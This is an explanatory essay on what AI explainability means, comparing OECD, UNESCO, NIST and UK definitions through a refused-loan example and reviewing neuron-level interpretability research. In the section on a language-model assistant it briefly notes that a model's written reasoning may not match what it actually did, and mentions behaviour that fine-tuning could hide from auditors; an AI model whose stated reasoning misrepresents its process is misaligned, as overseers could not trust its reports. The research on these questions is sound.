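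*Transparency and Explainability*, teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance throughout the design, development and use of a system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language that means something to the people affected. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, makes the same distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*. So for process-level intelligibility, the applicant mostly needs an outcome-based explanation.

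Applied to the loan, the two kinds look like this:

| Subject | Outcome-based explanation | Process-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Two missed payments and a short history gave her a 14 per cent chance; the bank requires 50 | How the firm chose a type of model that could yield reasons, and how the bank prepares its letters |
| Data | Which three figures the bank used, and where it got them | Which past loans the firm trained the model on, and how it checked them |
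| Fairness | Whether a man with the same record would have got the same answer | What the firm tested for bias, and the results |
| Responsibility | How to ask for a human review | Who at the firm and the bank answers for each stage |

The software firm could fill in most of the right-hand column without knowing that this applicant exists. Its documents might show excellent practice throughout, and she would still not know why the bank refused her. She could learn exactly why from the left-hand column without finding out that the firm had trained the model on badly chosen loans.

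The Alan Turing Institute wants people to have both. It says that an adequate explanation of an outcome has to confirm that the outcome meets criteria the team set during design. This is a higher standard than the OECD's, because the bank has to justify the decision as well as explain it.

The distinction doesn't match the one between the whole and the parts, either. The institute says an outcome-based explanation of reasons should include how the model's components turn inputs into outputs, so that people know what role each component played. It then asks for a plain-language translation and an account of how the statistical result applies to the individual. The table of weights and the bank's letter would therefore both belong to the same outcome-based explanation, with the table used to write the letter.

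### Whom the OECD expects to explain

The OECD calls on all AI actors to implement its principles "according to their respective roles". It defines AI actors as those who play an active part in a system's life cycle, including organisations and individuals that "deploy or operate AI". On a natural reading, this includes both the software firm and the bank, so both should help the applicant understand why she was refused. However, Principle 1.3 does not specify which part of this work each should do.

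The OECD has since offered companies more detail. OECD (2026) is its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence here means the steps a company takes to find and deal with harm that it might cause or contribute to. The guidance is voluntary and sorts companies by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, computing power and capital.
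- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services.

The OECD names financial institutions in Group 3, so the bank belongs there and the software firm in Group 2. In the OECD's principles, to "deploy" a system means to make it available for use, which is what the software firm does when it sells the model. The EU's "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, is closer to Group 3. The OECD's principle on accountability also mentions "AI system users" separately from AI actors, so it is not certain that a bank that only uses a bought model is an AI actor at all.

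The OECD guidance assigns explanation tasks in its examples of how to prevent and reduce harm, nearly all of them to Group 2. Companies in this group should set up ways to give people clear and meaningful explanations of automated decisions, especially decisions that may significantly affect them. The explanations should cover the logic, the main parameters and the potential outcomes, at a level the average user can understand. Group 2 should also make its disclosures clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output. This disclosure recommendation addresses the worst gap in UNESCO's text, because it means the software firm should inform the bank.

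Group 3 companies have much less to do. When they use AI in products and services, they could run independent tests where feasible, and should consider disclosing when AI has produced or informed an output, and to what extent. When they use AI for operational decisions, they may need to engage with their workers, which can include telling them about the system's design and intended use. So the bank's employees could get more information than its applicants.

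Taken literally, this assigns the letter to the wrong company. The software firm has never dealt with the applicant, may not know the bank's threshold, and can't reverse the refusal. Other readings are possible. The groups overlap, and a bank that runs the model every day with its own threshold is arguably operating it, although the OECD refers to operating a system "for customers". The item on disclosure refers readers to a box that explains explainability. The OECD also says that most of its examples are for Group 2, that the other groups still have to deal with harm they cause, and that no company should shift its responsibility to another. A conscientious bank would conclude from these general statements that it should write the letter, even though the OECD explicitly assigns the task to its supplier.

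In the box, the OECD slightly revises the definition, so that explainability now means enabling "stakeholders" to understand how an outcome "is determined". Stakeholders include everyone involved with a system as well as everyone affected by it, and "is determined" suits a general account of a model better than the earlier "was arrived at". The OECD also says developers need explainability to learn from a system's failures, a reason that isn't in the commentary on Principle 1.3. A letter about missed payments would be of little use to them, because they would need to know which part of the system went wrong. The guidance widens the definition but keeps the aim of letting the people affected challenge an outcome.

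### Could a comforting story be enough?

A weakness of these definitions is that they measure an explanation by its effect on the reader, and a simple, plausible but false explanation may make her feel she understands more than a true one would. The ICO starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as details or reasons that make something clear or easy to understand, and a false reason can do that well. The Alan Turing Institute comes close to encouraging such explanations when it notes that explaining a system's likely effects can help reassure people that AI will be beneficial.

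Even a true explanation can mislead the person affected. Suppose the bank's file on the applicant is wrong, and she has never missed a payment and has two years of credit history. With the right figures, her probability would be 52 per cent and she would get the loan. The bank writes that an income of 66,000 would have been enough. This is true of the calculation it ran, easy to understand and not insulting. She accepts that she doesn't earn enough and never finds out about the errors.

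The OECD, however, asks for more than a feeling of understanding. It asks for explanations that let individuals "understand and challenge the outcome". The letter about income fails that test because it leaves out the only facts the applicant could have disputed. An explanation that misdescribed the calculation would also fail, because she would be challenging something that played no part in the refusal. The OECD never uses the word "faithful", but its requirement that people be able to challenge a result implies much of what the word means.

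This is a good answer, and it was better in 2019, when the principle itself tied the challenge to information about factors and logic. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't mention a challenge, but it offers some protection because the factors must have influenced the result. That rules out invented factors and arguably the omission of anything important. The UK's "access" would also help if it meant the applicant could see her file.

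A right to challenge a decision helps only people who suspect that something is wrong, and a well-written but inaccurate letter can remove that suspicion. Somebody else would have to find the inaccuracies by comparing letters with the calculations behind them. Under the OECD's accountability principle, AI actors should ensure traceability so that people can analyse a system's outputs and get responses to their inquiries. The resulting records would make the comparison possible, but the OECD doesn't ask anyone to use them to check explanations.

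## What it means to understand the parts

Someone who compares a bank's letters with the calculations behind them has to understand those calculations. The loan formula takes a few minutes to understand. For larger systems, researchers disagree about what counts as understanding a part, and sometimes about what the parts are.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton separated explanations given after the fact, such as the bank's letter, from transparency, which means some understanding of how a model works. Transparency can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its components (decomposability) or the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency).

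### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

A model has simulatability if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, using the inputs and the parameters (the numbers that are set in training, such as the weights). A person can easily do this for the loan formula. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is so limited that estimates of a reasonable time can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. By any of those estimates, nobody can simulate a model with a billion parameters.

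Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The weight of −0.8, for example, can be explained as the penalty for a missed payment. A model that runs on anonymised columns of data is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple, because its inputs have no intuitive explanation.

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for modern neural networks, and that researchers did not understand why the methods used to train them worked well.

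Later papers define these terms differently. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure a finished model uses to produce its output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its answer. A supplier that promises "algorithmic transparency" could be promising to explain either how it trained the model or how the model runs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. For example, a clerk who has the loan formula with inputs labelled x, y and z can calculate a score of −1.8 from 30, 2 and 1 without knowing that the 2 stands for missed payments or where the weights came from.

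### An exact definition

UNESCO's demand about "each algorithmic building block" is closest to decomposability. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) supports this reading, since it equates decomposability with understanding a model "on a modular level". But the demand also covers each part's contribution to the outcome, which Lipton's definition leaves out. An exact definition of component understandability therefore needs three conditions. Given some division of a system into parts, a person understands the components if she can:

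- say what every input and output stands for;
- predict what each part will produce from what goes into it, using a description that means something to her;
- say how the outcome would change if that part worked differently.

Without the words "means something to her", almost any computer program would meet the standard. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 summary from the AI developer Anthropic, makes this point about neural networks. Each unit in a trained network does simple arithmetic, so researchers know the network's mathematics exactly, but they don't know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

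This definition doesn't require simulatability, since a team could divide the parts among its members. But when parts interact, the condition about outcomes comes closer to requiring it, because nobody can state one part's contribution without knowing about others.

The definition also does not require algorithmic transparency. An auditor can know exactly what the 0.8 does without knowing why training produced that number and not 0.5. An applicant who asks why a missed payment counts so heavily is asking about the training procedure and the past loans, which even a perfect account of the parts would not explain.

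There is no standard way to test whether someone meets these conditions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring either simulatability or decomposability. Its own survey measured simulatability by asking people what a formula's output would be, and decomposability by asking how the formula would behave as one variable moved within a range. The second kind of question comes close to testing the condition about outcomes. Such questions are easy to write for a formula with a few variables, but someone must already have decided what the parts are.

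### A points-based scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each fact about her and add them up. The software firm can turn the loan formula into a scorecard by multiplying everything by ten and grouping similar values into bands. The applicant starts at −20, gains 15 points for an income in the low thirties, loses 16 for two missed payments and gains 3 for one year of history. She ends up with −18 and needs 0 to get the loan.

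The obvious part here is one row of the card. Understanding it means knowing which applicants fall into the band, how many points it carries and how the bank works out the underlying fact. Anyone with the card and its documentation can understand a row this way today. According to a technical report that Lipton cites, the American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression for its credit models partly because it is interpretable. The models' inputs include bands for the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments and the debt ratio. Someone who understands the debt ratio row can also see its weakness. A borrower can improve the ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which does not make her more able to repay.

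Even so, people can read too much into a row. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model may depend heavily on which other inputs the model includes. Vaccination can be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the software firm dropped credit history from the loan model and retrained it, the weight on income would probably change, because people with long histories tend to earn more. So 0.05 is what income adds in this formula, not the effect of income on repayment. Lipton also denies that linear models are interpretable by nature. A card with 5,000 rows would still be decomposable, but it would be too large for anyone to hold in mind.

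### Several hundred decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has missed more than one payment, with a number at the end of each path. Many lenders' models add up the numbers from hundreds of small trees. Boosting, a common training method, builds these trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

A decision tree four questions deep contains up to 15 questions and 16 possible results, each a number. A model with 500 such trees therefore has up to 7,500 questions and 8,000 numbers. A prediction for one applicant uses at most four questions per tree, or 2,000 in all. Lipton noted this difference between the size of a tree model and the work needed for one prediction, and suggested that simulatability might have a separate version for each. In practice, the 500-tree model is not simulatable under either version.

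Whether it passes as decomposable depends on the choice of part:

- If a part is a single question, the model does well, because each question has a plain meaning.
- If a part is a whole tree, it does badly. The 212th tree corrects whatever errors the first 211 happened to leave, and there is usually no short description of that.
- If a part is everything the model does with one input, such as income, the answer depends on whether the trees mix inputs.

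This last division can work very well if the developer plans for it. When each tree uses only one input, the developer can add all the income trees together into a single curve that shows how the score changes with income. The result is a generalised additive model, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* counts as mostly decomposable. Alternatively, the developer can use one small tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, and also tests a method that searches for the smallest adequate tree.

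An ordinary ensemble that mixes its inputs offers neither of these. Its developer can print every question in its trees, and a very literal reader of UNESCO might accept the printout as an account of each building block. But the printout would still not meet the condition about outcomes, because nobody could tell from it what difference tree 212 made to the people the bank refused.

### From neurons to circuits

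People can't start by reading a neural network's parts, because the parts aren't labeled. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to label them. Anthropic (2023) describes the field's aim as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out what each component does and how the components interact.

The smallest natural component is the neuron. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The resulting number is its activation, and researchers say a neuron fires when that number is far from zero. In a language model, each neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A researcher can therefore describe both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the total when it does.

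Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many seem to fire for unrelated reasons. In one famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This property, called polysemanticity, led researchers to look for concepts in combinations of neurons. Suppose a network represents "cat" by setting neurons A and B both to 1, and "car" by setting A to 1 and B to −1. Neuron A has the same value for both, so it can't distinguish them alone, but the sum of A and B is 2 for a cat and 0 for a car. A fixed set of weights for combining neurons, such as this sum, defines a direction in the network's activity, and a direction that stands for a concept is called a feature.

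The idea of features may also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. A network with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions that do not overlap, but for far more that overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are active at any moment, slight overlaps cause little interference, so a network could store many more concepts than it has neurons. This is the superposition hypothesis. To find the features, researchers usually train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

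Features and neurons feed into one another, and a group that carries out a task together is called a circuit. In a simple circuit for answering a question about the capital of France, a feature for France and a feature for capital cities might both raise the activity of a feature for Paris.

At this point, the circuit is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers change a part and watch the output. They can switch a feature off, which is called ablation, and see whether the model still answers "Paris". They can also turn a feature up, as Anthropic once did publicly by setting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially high in its model Claude, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution.

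These tests are needed because labels alone can be misleading. When Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, they found several features that fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Their labels were much the same, but the features had different effects on what the model did.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon reacting to human emotions. Similar errors have occurred in AI research. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and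 state how uncertain it is. An auditor who receives a labelled diagram of a credit network should likewise ask whether the same method would produce an equally plausible diagram of a network with random weights.

### Whether neurons have one job

For several years, the standard view was that neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". That year, Anthropic's raters could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in a small language model, and in an OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even on the most generous measure.

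Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata that disputes the standard view. Cammarata started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Activations can be positive or negative, and he treats each neuron's two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

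Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to be detecting a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). In a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In his account, most neurons that look muddled started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

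Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts and on what the reader accepts as "one thing". A broad enough description can make almost any neuron seem to have one job, so the estimate needs tests that don't rely on a person's sense of what belongs together.

Several other studies provide some. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. That removes one reason for training a second model. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, reported three tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

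| Test | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | The model's prediction error rises by 2.9% | An average can hide serious damage in rare cases |
| Predict from a written description whether a neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy | The comparison is with random text, which is easy to tell apart |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description | This recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off | About a quarter of the effect is still missing |

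The replacement test is the most impressive because it checks whether a description can replace the part. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated functions, and their descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

Anthropic's own contribution in November was *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap mainly studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes them fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, adding the name John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%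 or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

This goes well beyond what anyone could show in 2023. The blanket claim that individual neurons are unreadable now looks wrong, at least for the open models researchers have tested, but that doesn't mean anyone understands these models.

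### How much behaviour researchers can explain

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons do something a person could name. He doesn't claim that anyone has named them all, or worked out how they combine to produce an answer. If he is right, a neural network resembles the ensemble of 500 trees, where a person can read every question but no one can understand the whole.

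The numbers are also much larger than for the trees. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one block of neurons out of their test. With that block included, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same limit, rather than the reported 7.8%.

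Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write their descriptions, so people do not have to do this work by hand. That makes a complete catalogue of neurons conceivable. But if one AI system writes the catalogue and another checks it, it would still be unclear who understands the model.

Researchers have had more success in explaining single answers, but even the best available method is limited. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that this method, which traces circuits, gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. The published examples came from that quarter. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure can't be read as a share of all the model's behaviour.

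Leading developers have meanwhile become less interested in a complete account. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of a particular bad behaviour. These are sensible priorities for a safety team, but a regulator who expects developers to account for every building block should know that at least two of them no longer have this as their main goal.

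### A language model with instructions, documents and tools

Suppose the bank now adds an assistant for its loan officers. A language model receives written instructions from the bank, a search program fetches the applicant's credit file and the bank's lending policy, and the model can call the loan formula as a tool. The model then writes a recommendation. These parts are very different, and some are much easier to understand than others.

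The loan formula is as clear as it was before. The documents are readable too, but the search program that picked them may contain its own neural network, and a missing document can matter as much as one that is there. The instructions are in plain English, but reading them only shows what the bank wanted. If the bank writes "take the applicant's circumstances into account", nobody can tell from those words whether the model will recommend more loans, recommend fewer, or write longer letters without changing its recommendations.

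The bank can find out by deleting the sentence, running the same application again and comparing the recommendations. It can do the same with part of a document, such as the page that records the missed payments. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the bank would need to repeat each run many times before attributing a change to the deletion. This is ablation again, on a larger scale, and it meets the condition about outcomes fairly well for everything except the model itself.

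There are even more parts to examine inside the model, because a recommendation can run to hundreds of tokens. Anthropic found that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough by itself, because that reasoning may not match what the model did. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, and Lindsey reports a large increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.2.

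*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer technique, the J-lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it doesn't write them. A researcher might use it to see that "late payer" was active before the assistant wrote anything about the applicant's income. However, Viswanath, in a forum comment, quotes the developers' estimate that the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath's experiments on an open Llama model suggest that the rest can still change what a model writes.

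| System | A part | What understanding it requires | Whether people can have it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | A row of points | What the band covers and what it adds | Yes |
| 500 trees | A question, a tree or one input's combined effect | What the part does and how it changes the total | For single questions; for the rest, only if the developer restricts the model |
| Neural network | A neuron, feature or circuit | A description that predicts its activity, and a test that changes it | For many parts of open models, but not for a whole large model |
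| Language model with instructions, documents and tools | Each of these, and the model itself | What each one contains, and how the output changes without it | Mostly for the instructions, documents and tools; only in part for the model |

### Who can do this work

Reading neurons, switching them off and tracing circuits all require access to the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it authorizes have that access. A bank that pays to use Anthropic's Claude, for example, can't study it this way.

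Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power and skill can study how the models' parts function. Goodfire didn't build the Qwen models it studied, and inneratom-ai tested 23 models from several companies. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, offers free, ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods would work on models whose designs are secret. The best evidence about neurons therefore comes largely from open models rather than the closed ones that many companies use.

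Outside auditors can also do this work if they have access to the weights. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which could help an auditor find behaviour that the extra training had hidden in the model. The auditor needs both versions of the model. A bank that fine-tunes an open model has both and could hand them over, but for a closed model the auditor would depend on the developer.

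Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee understanding how it works. In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. The bank is in a weaker position than the developers because it uses a closed model. It can rewrite the instructions, swap the documents and record what changes, but it cannot switch off individual neurons.

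## NIST's definition and the words that change places

People who can inspect a model's inner workings and people who only receive its results need different kinds of explanation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has a separate word for each kind. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the purpose its designers gave it. UNESCO uses "explainability" for both ideas. NIST's separate terms would be a simple improvement if other people used them the same way, but many use them the other way round.

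### What happened, how and why

NIST also separates both words from transparency, and gives each of the three a question that it can answer. For the refused loan, the answers might look like this:

| Word | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The bank ran the application through a model it had bought, got a probability of 14 per cent and refused the loan |
| Explainability | How? | The formula produced a score of −1.8, which converts to 0.14, and the bank's threshold is 0.5 |
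| Interpretability | Why, and what does it mean to the user? | With two missed payments and a short history, the applicant looks unlikely to repay |

NIST defines transparency more broadly than "what happened", as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. That information ranges from the training data and the structure of the model to who decided to deploy it and when. NIST adds that people often need transparency to get redress for an incorrect output, a point it doesn't make about explainability or interpretability.

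NIST's two words match component understandability and process-level intelligibility only roughly, because UNESCO separates the outcome from the parts, whereas NIST separates mechanism from meaning. The sentence "the model scored you at 14 per cent and we require 50" describes a mechanism, so under NIST's definitions it belongs to explainability. But it describes the whole process, and an applicant with no training can follow it. It also describes how the outcome "was arrived at", which is what the OECD wants people to understand.

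NIST's "representation of the mechanisms" can be quite rough. A developer doesn't have to describe every part or say what each contributed, so NIST's explainability requires less than UNESCO's, which covers "each algorithmic building block".

The mention of purpose adds something to the definition. Suppose another bank uses a model that predicts profit instead of repayment. The model might give a low score to a reliable customer who pays her debts off early and so pays little interest. If she assumed that the score measured her reliability, she would misread it, even if she could see every weight in the model.

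### The psychology behind the split

For more on these ideas, NIST refers readers to two of its earlier reports. One of them, NISTIR 8367, contains the argument for having two words. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people take in information and use it to decide. The argument has four premises:

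1. People form several mental representations of the same information at once. One is verbatim, which means precise and detailed, such as "a 14 per cent chance of repaying". Others are gists, simple versions that keep the point, such as "probably won't repay".
2. People prefer to decide on the simplest gist that still makes a meaningful distinction. If "some" against "none" doesn't separate their options, they try "more" against "less", and after that the exact figures.
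3. Extracting a gist takes background knowledge, and choosing on the basis of one takes values. People differ in their knowledge, skills and personality, so they differ in how well they can turn detail into meaning.
4. Machine learning models have no gists. They follow exact rules, so a description of how a model reached its result tends to be detailed and technical.

Broniatowski concludes that developers and users need different outputs. A developer debugging a model needs to know how it produced a result, regardless of what the result means, while a user making a decision needs to know what the result means, in only as much detail as the decision requires.

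A gist in this theory is more than a vague version of the facts, as one of Broniatowski's examples shows. Four hypothetical models sort malicious online accounts from harmless ones. One is right 52.4% of the time and another only 26.7%. A novice would rank the second model lower. A computer scientist who knows that the two kinds of account are equally common would get the useful gist that the novice misses in the same figures: the first model is hardly better than a coin toss, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if someone reversed all its answers.

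The general psychology rests on decades of experiments, but in 2021 there was much less evidence about AI explanations in particular. Broniatowski cites preliminary data in which a leading explanation method did not help people retrieve the right number, although a more accurate AI system did. In another experiment, a model with only a few inputs did not improve people's predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes because it gave them too much to take in. These results are a good reason to doubt that showing users more of the mechanism will help them. They are weaker support for the claim that users do better with a gist, because establishing that requires a direct comparison.

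Many studies also don't report the differences between people that the third premise depends on. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles containing 121 studies of how people use explanations. Only 34 of those studies reported what participants knew about AI, and 57 reported what they knew about the system's subject area.

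### A warning light and a rejected tenant

Broniatowski's shortest example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

The driver can manage without the explanation here only because a mechanic will deal with it. The driver should do the same thing whether the fuel pump or the sensor is faulty, and the mechanic will find out which. Elsewhere in the report, Broniatowski says this now takes a special tool that reads a diagnostic code and a mechanic who knows that make of car. A refused loan applicant usually has nobody comparable. If the bank tells her only what the result means, quite possibly no one will ever find out for her how the system produced it.

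In the longer example, which is closer to the loan, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject an applicant. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history. The explanation is that the developers trained a logistic regression with certain weights, and the equation gave this applicant a probability of success below the threshold. This explanation need not single out rental history, although an analyst with the equation could see that it made the largest difference.

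Broniatowski says the interpretation gives the applicant something to act on, because the solution is to establish a rental history, not to change the algorithm. That advice is sound if the record is correct and rental history deserves so much weight, but an applicant might want to dispute both assumptions. A footnote to the example mentions journalism about people whose loan and rental applications failed because of errors in their records.

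The example also shows that explanations and interpretations are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Broniatowski imagines a person explaining the rejection by saying that people without rental histories are a higher risk because they have no experience of paying rent on time. He classes this as a causal explanation, but it has much the same content as his interpretation, and an applicant could understand it without technical knowledge.

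### The applicant who wants to contest

Suppose the bank gives its applicant a good gist: "Your missed payments and short history make you too great a risk for us." This may be enough if she only wants to know whether to try again next year, but she needs more to contest the refusal, and how much more depends on her objection.

If she never missed those payments, she needs to know that the bank's file shows two missed payments and where the bank got that figure. If she thinks the penalty is too heavy, she needs the weight of −0.8 and some evidence about how people like her have repaid. She may also want to know whether correcting the file is worth the trouble, but the gist omits that a clean payment record alone would not have got her the loan.

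Broniatowski's premises are consistent with this. People choose the simplest representation that still makes a meaningful distinction, and someone contesting a decision needs to distinguish a correct calculation from a faulty one. "Too great a risk" fits both, so she needs something more precise. The weak step in his argument is going from how people decide to who should get which kind of explanation. What a person needs depends more on the decision she faces than on whether she is a developer or a user, and the same applicant can need the gist at one point and the weights later. Broniatowski comes close to this when he limits the detail to what is necessary for "a consequential decision". But a bank in a hurry is likely to remember his other claim, that detailed explanations are more suitable for technical practitioners.

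American credit law, which Broniatowski quotes at the start of the report, combines the two. Creditors must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors they "actually considered or scored".

NIST widens the gap slightly by openly assuming that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. That is sometimes true, but the applicant with the wrong file understands the output, and her problem is that it is wrong.

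### Four principles, and the one about accuracy

Nothing in NIST's definition of explainability requires the "representation" to be a true one. That requirement comes from the other report, NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. According to NIST's *AI Research* (2020), a web page on the agency's explainability work, a public draft and a workshop in January 2021 came before the final version of September 2021. The principles are:

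- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process worked.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

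Accuracy is the most important of these for anyone who wants to contest a decision. It rules out reassuring but false explanations, which a definition based only on the reader's understanding would allow. It applies to the explanation, not the decision. If the bank's file wrongly lists two missed payments and the model used them, a letter that gives them as the reason is still accurate.

The principle doesn't stop the bank from picking its main reason by choosing whom to compare the applicant with, since the explanation can still be accurate. Accuracy can also conflict with meaningfulness, because a fuller account of a complicated model is harder to understand. A gist can satisfy both principles, since leaving out detail doesn't in itself make an explanation inaccurate, but someone has to judge which details the audience doesn't need.

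Knowledge limits are easy to overlook because they seem to have little to do with explanation. Suppose the software firm trained the loan model only on people with at least two years of credit history. The model will still produce a probability for an applicant with one year, and the bank can explain that probability accurately and plainly. But the most useful thing the bank could tell her is that the training data included no one with a credit history as short as hers.

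The draft also set out five kinds of explanation, according to Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary, so NIST evidently did not expect one explanation to suit everybody. *In Terms of Explainability* goes further than the 2021 report and proposes making correctness part of the definition of explainability, so that an account that misdescribed the system would not count.

### The same words the other way round

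In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 specialists to define explainability and interpretability. All had experience explaining systems that process language. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's output or decision, and one of them added "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its internals. NIST uses the two words in nearly the opposite way.

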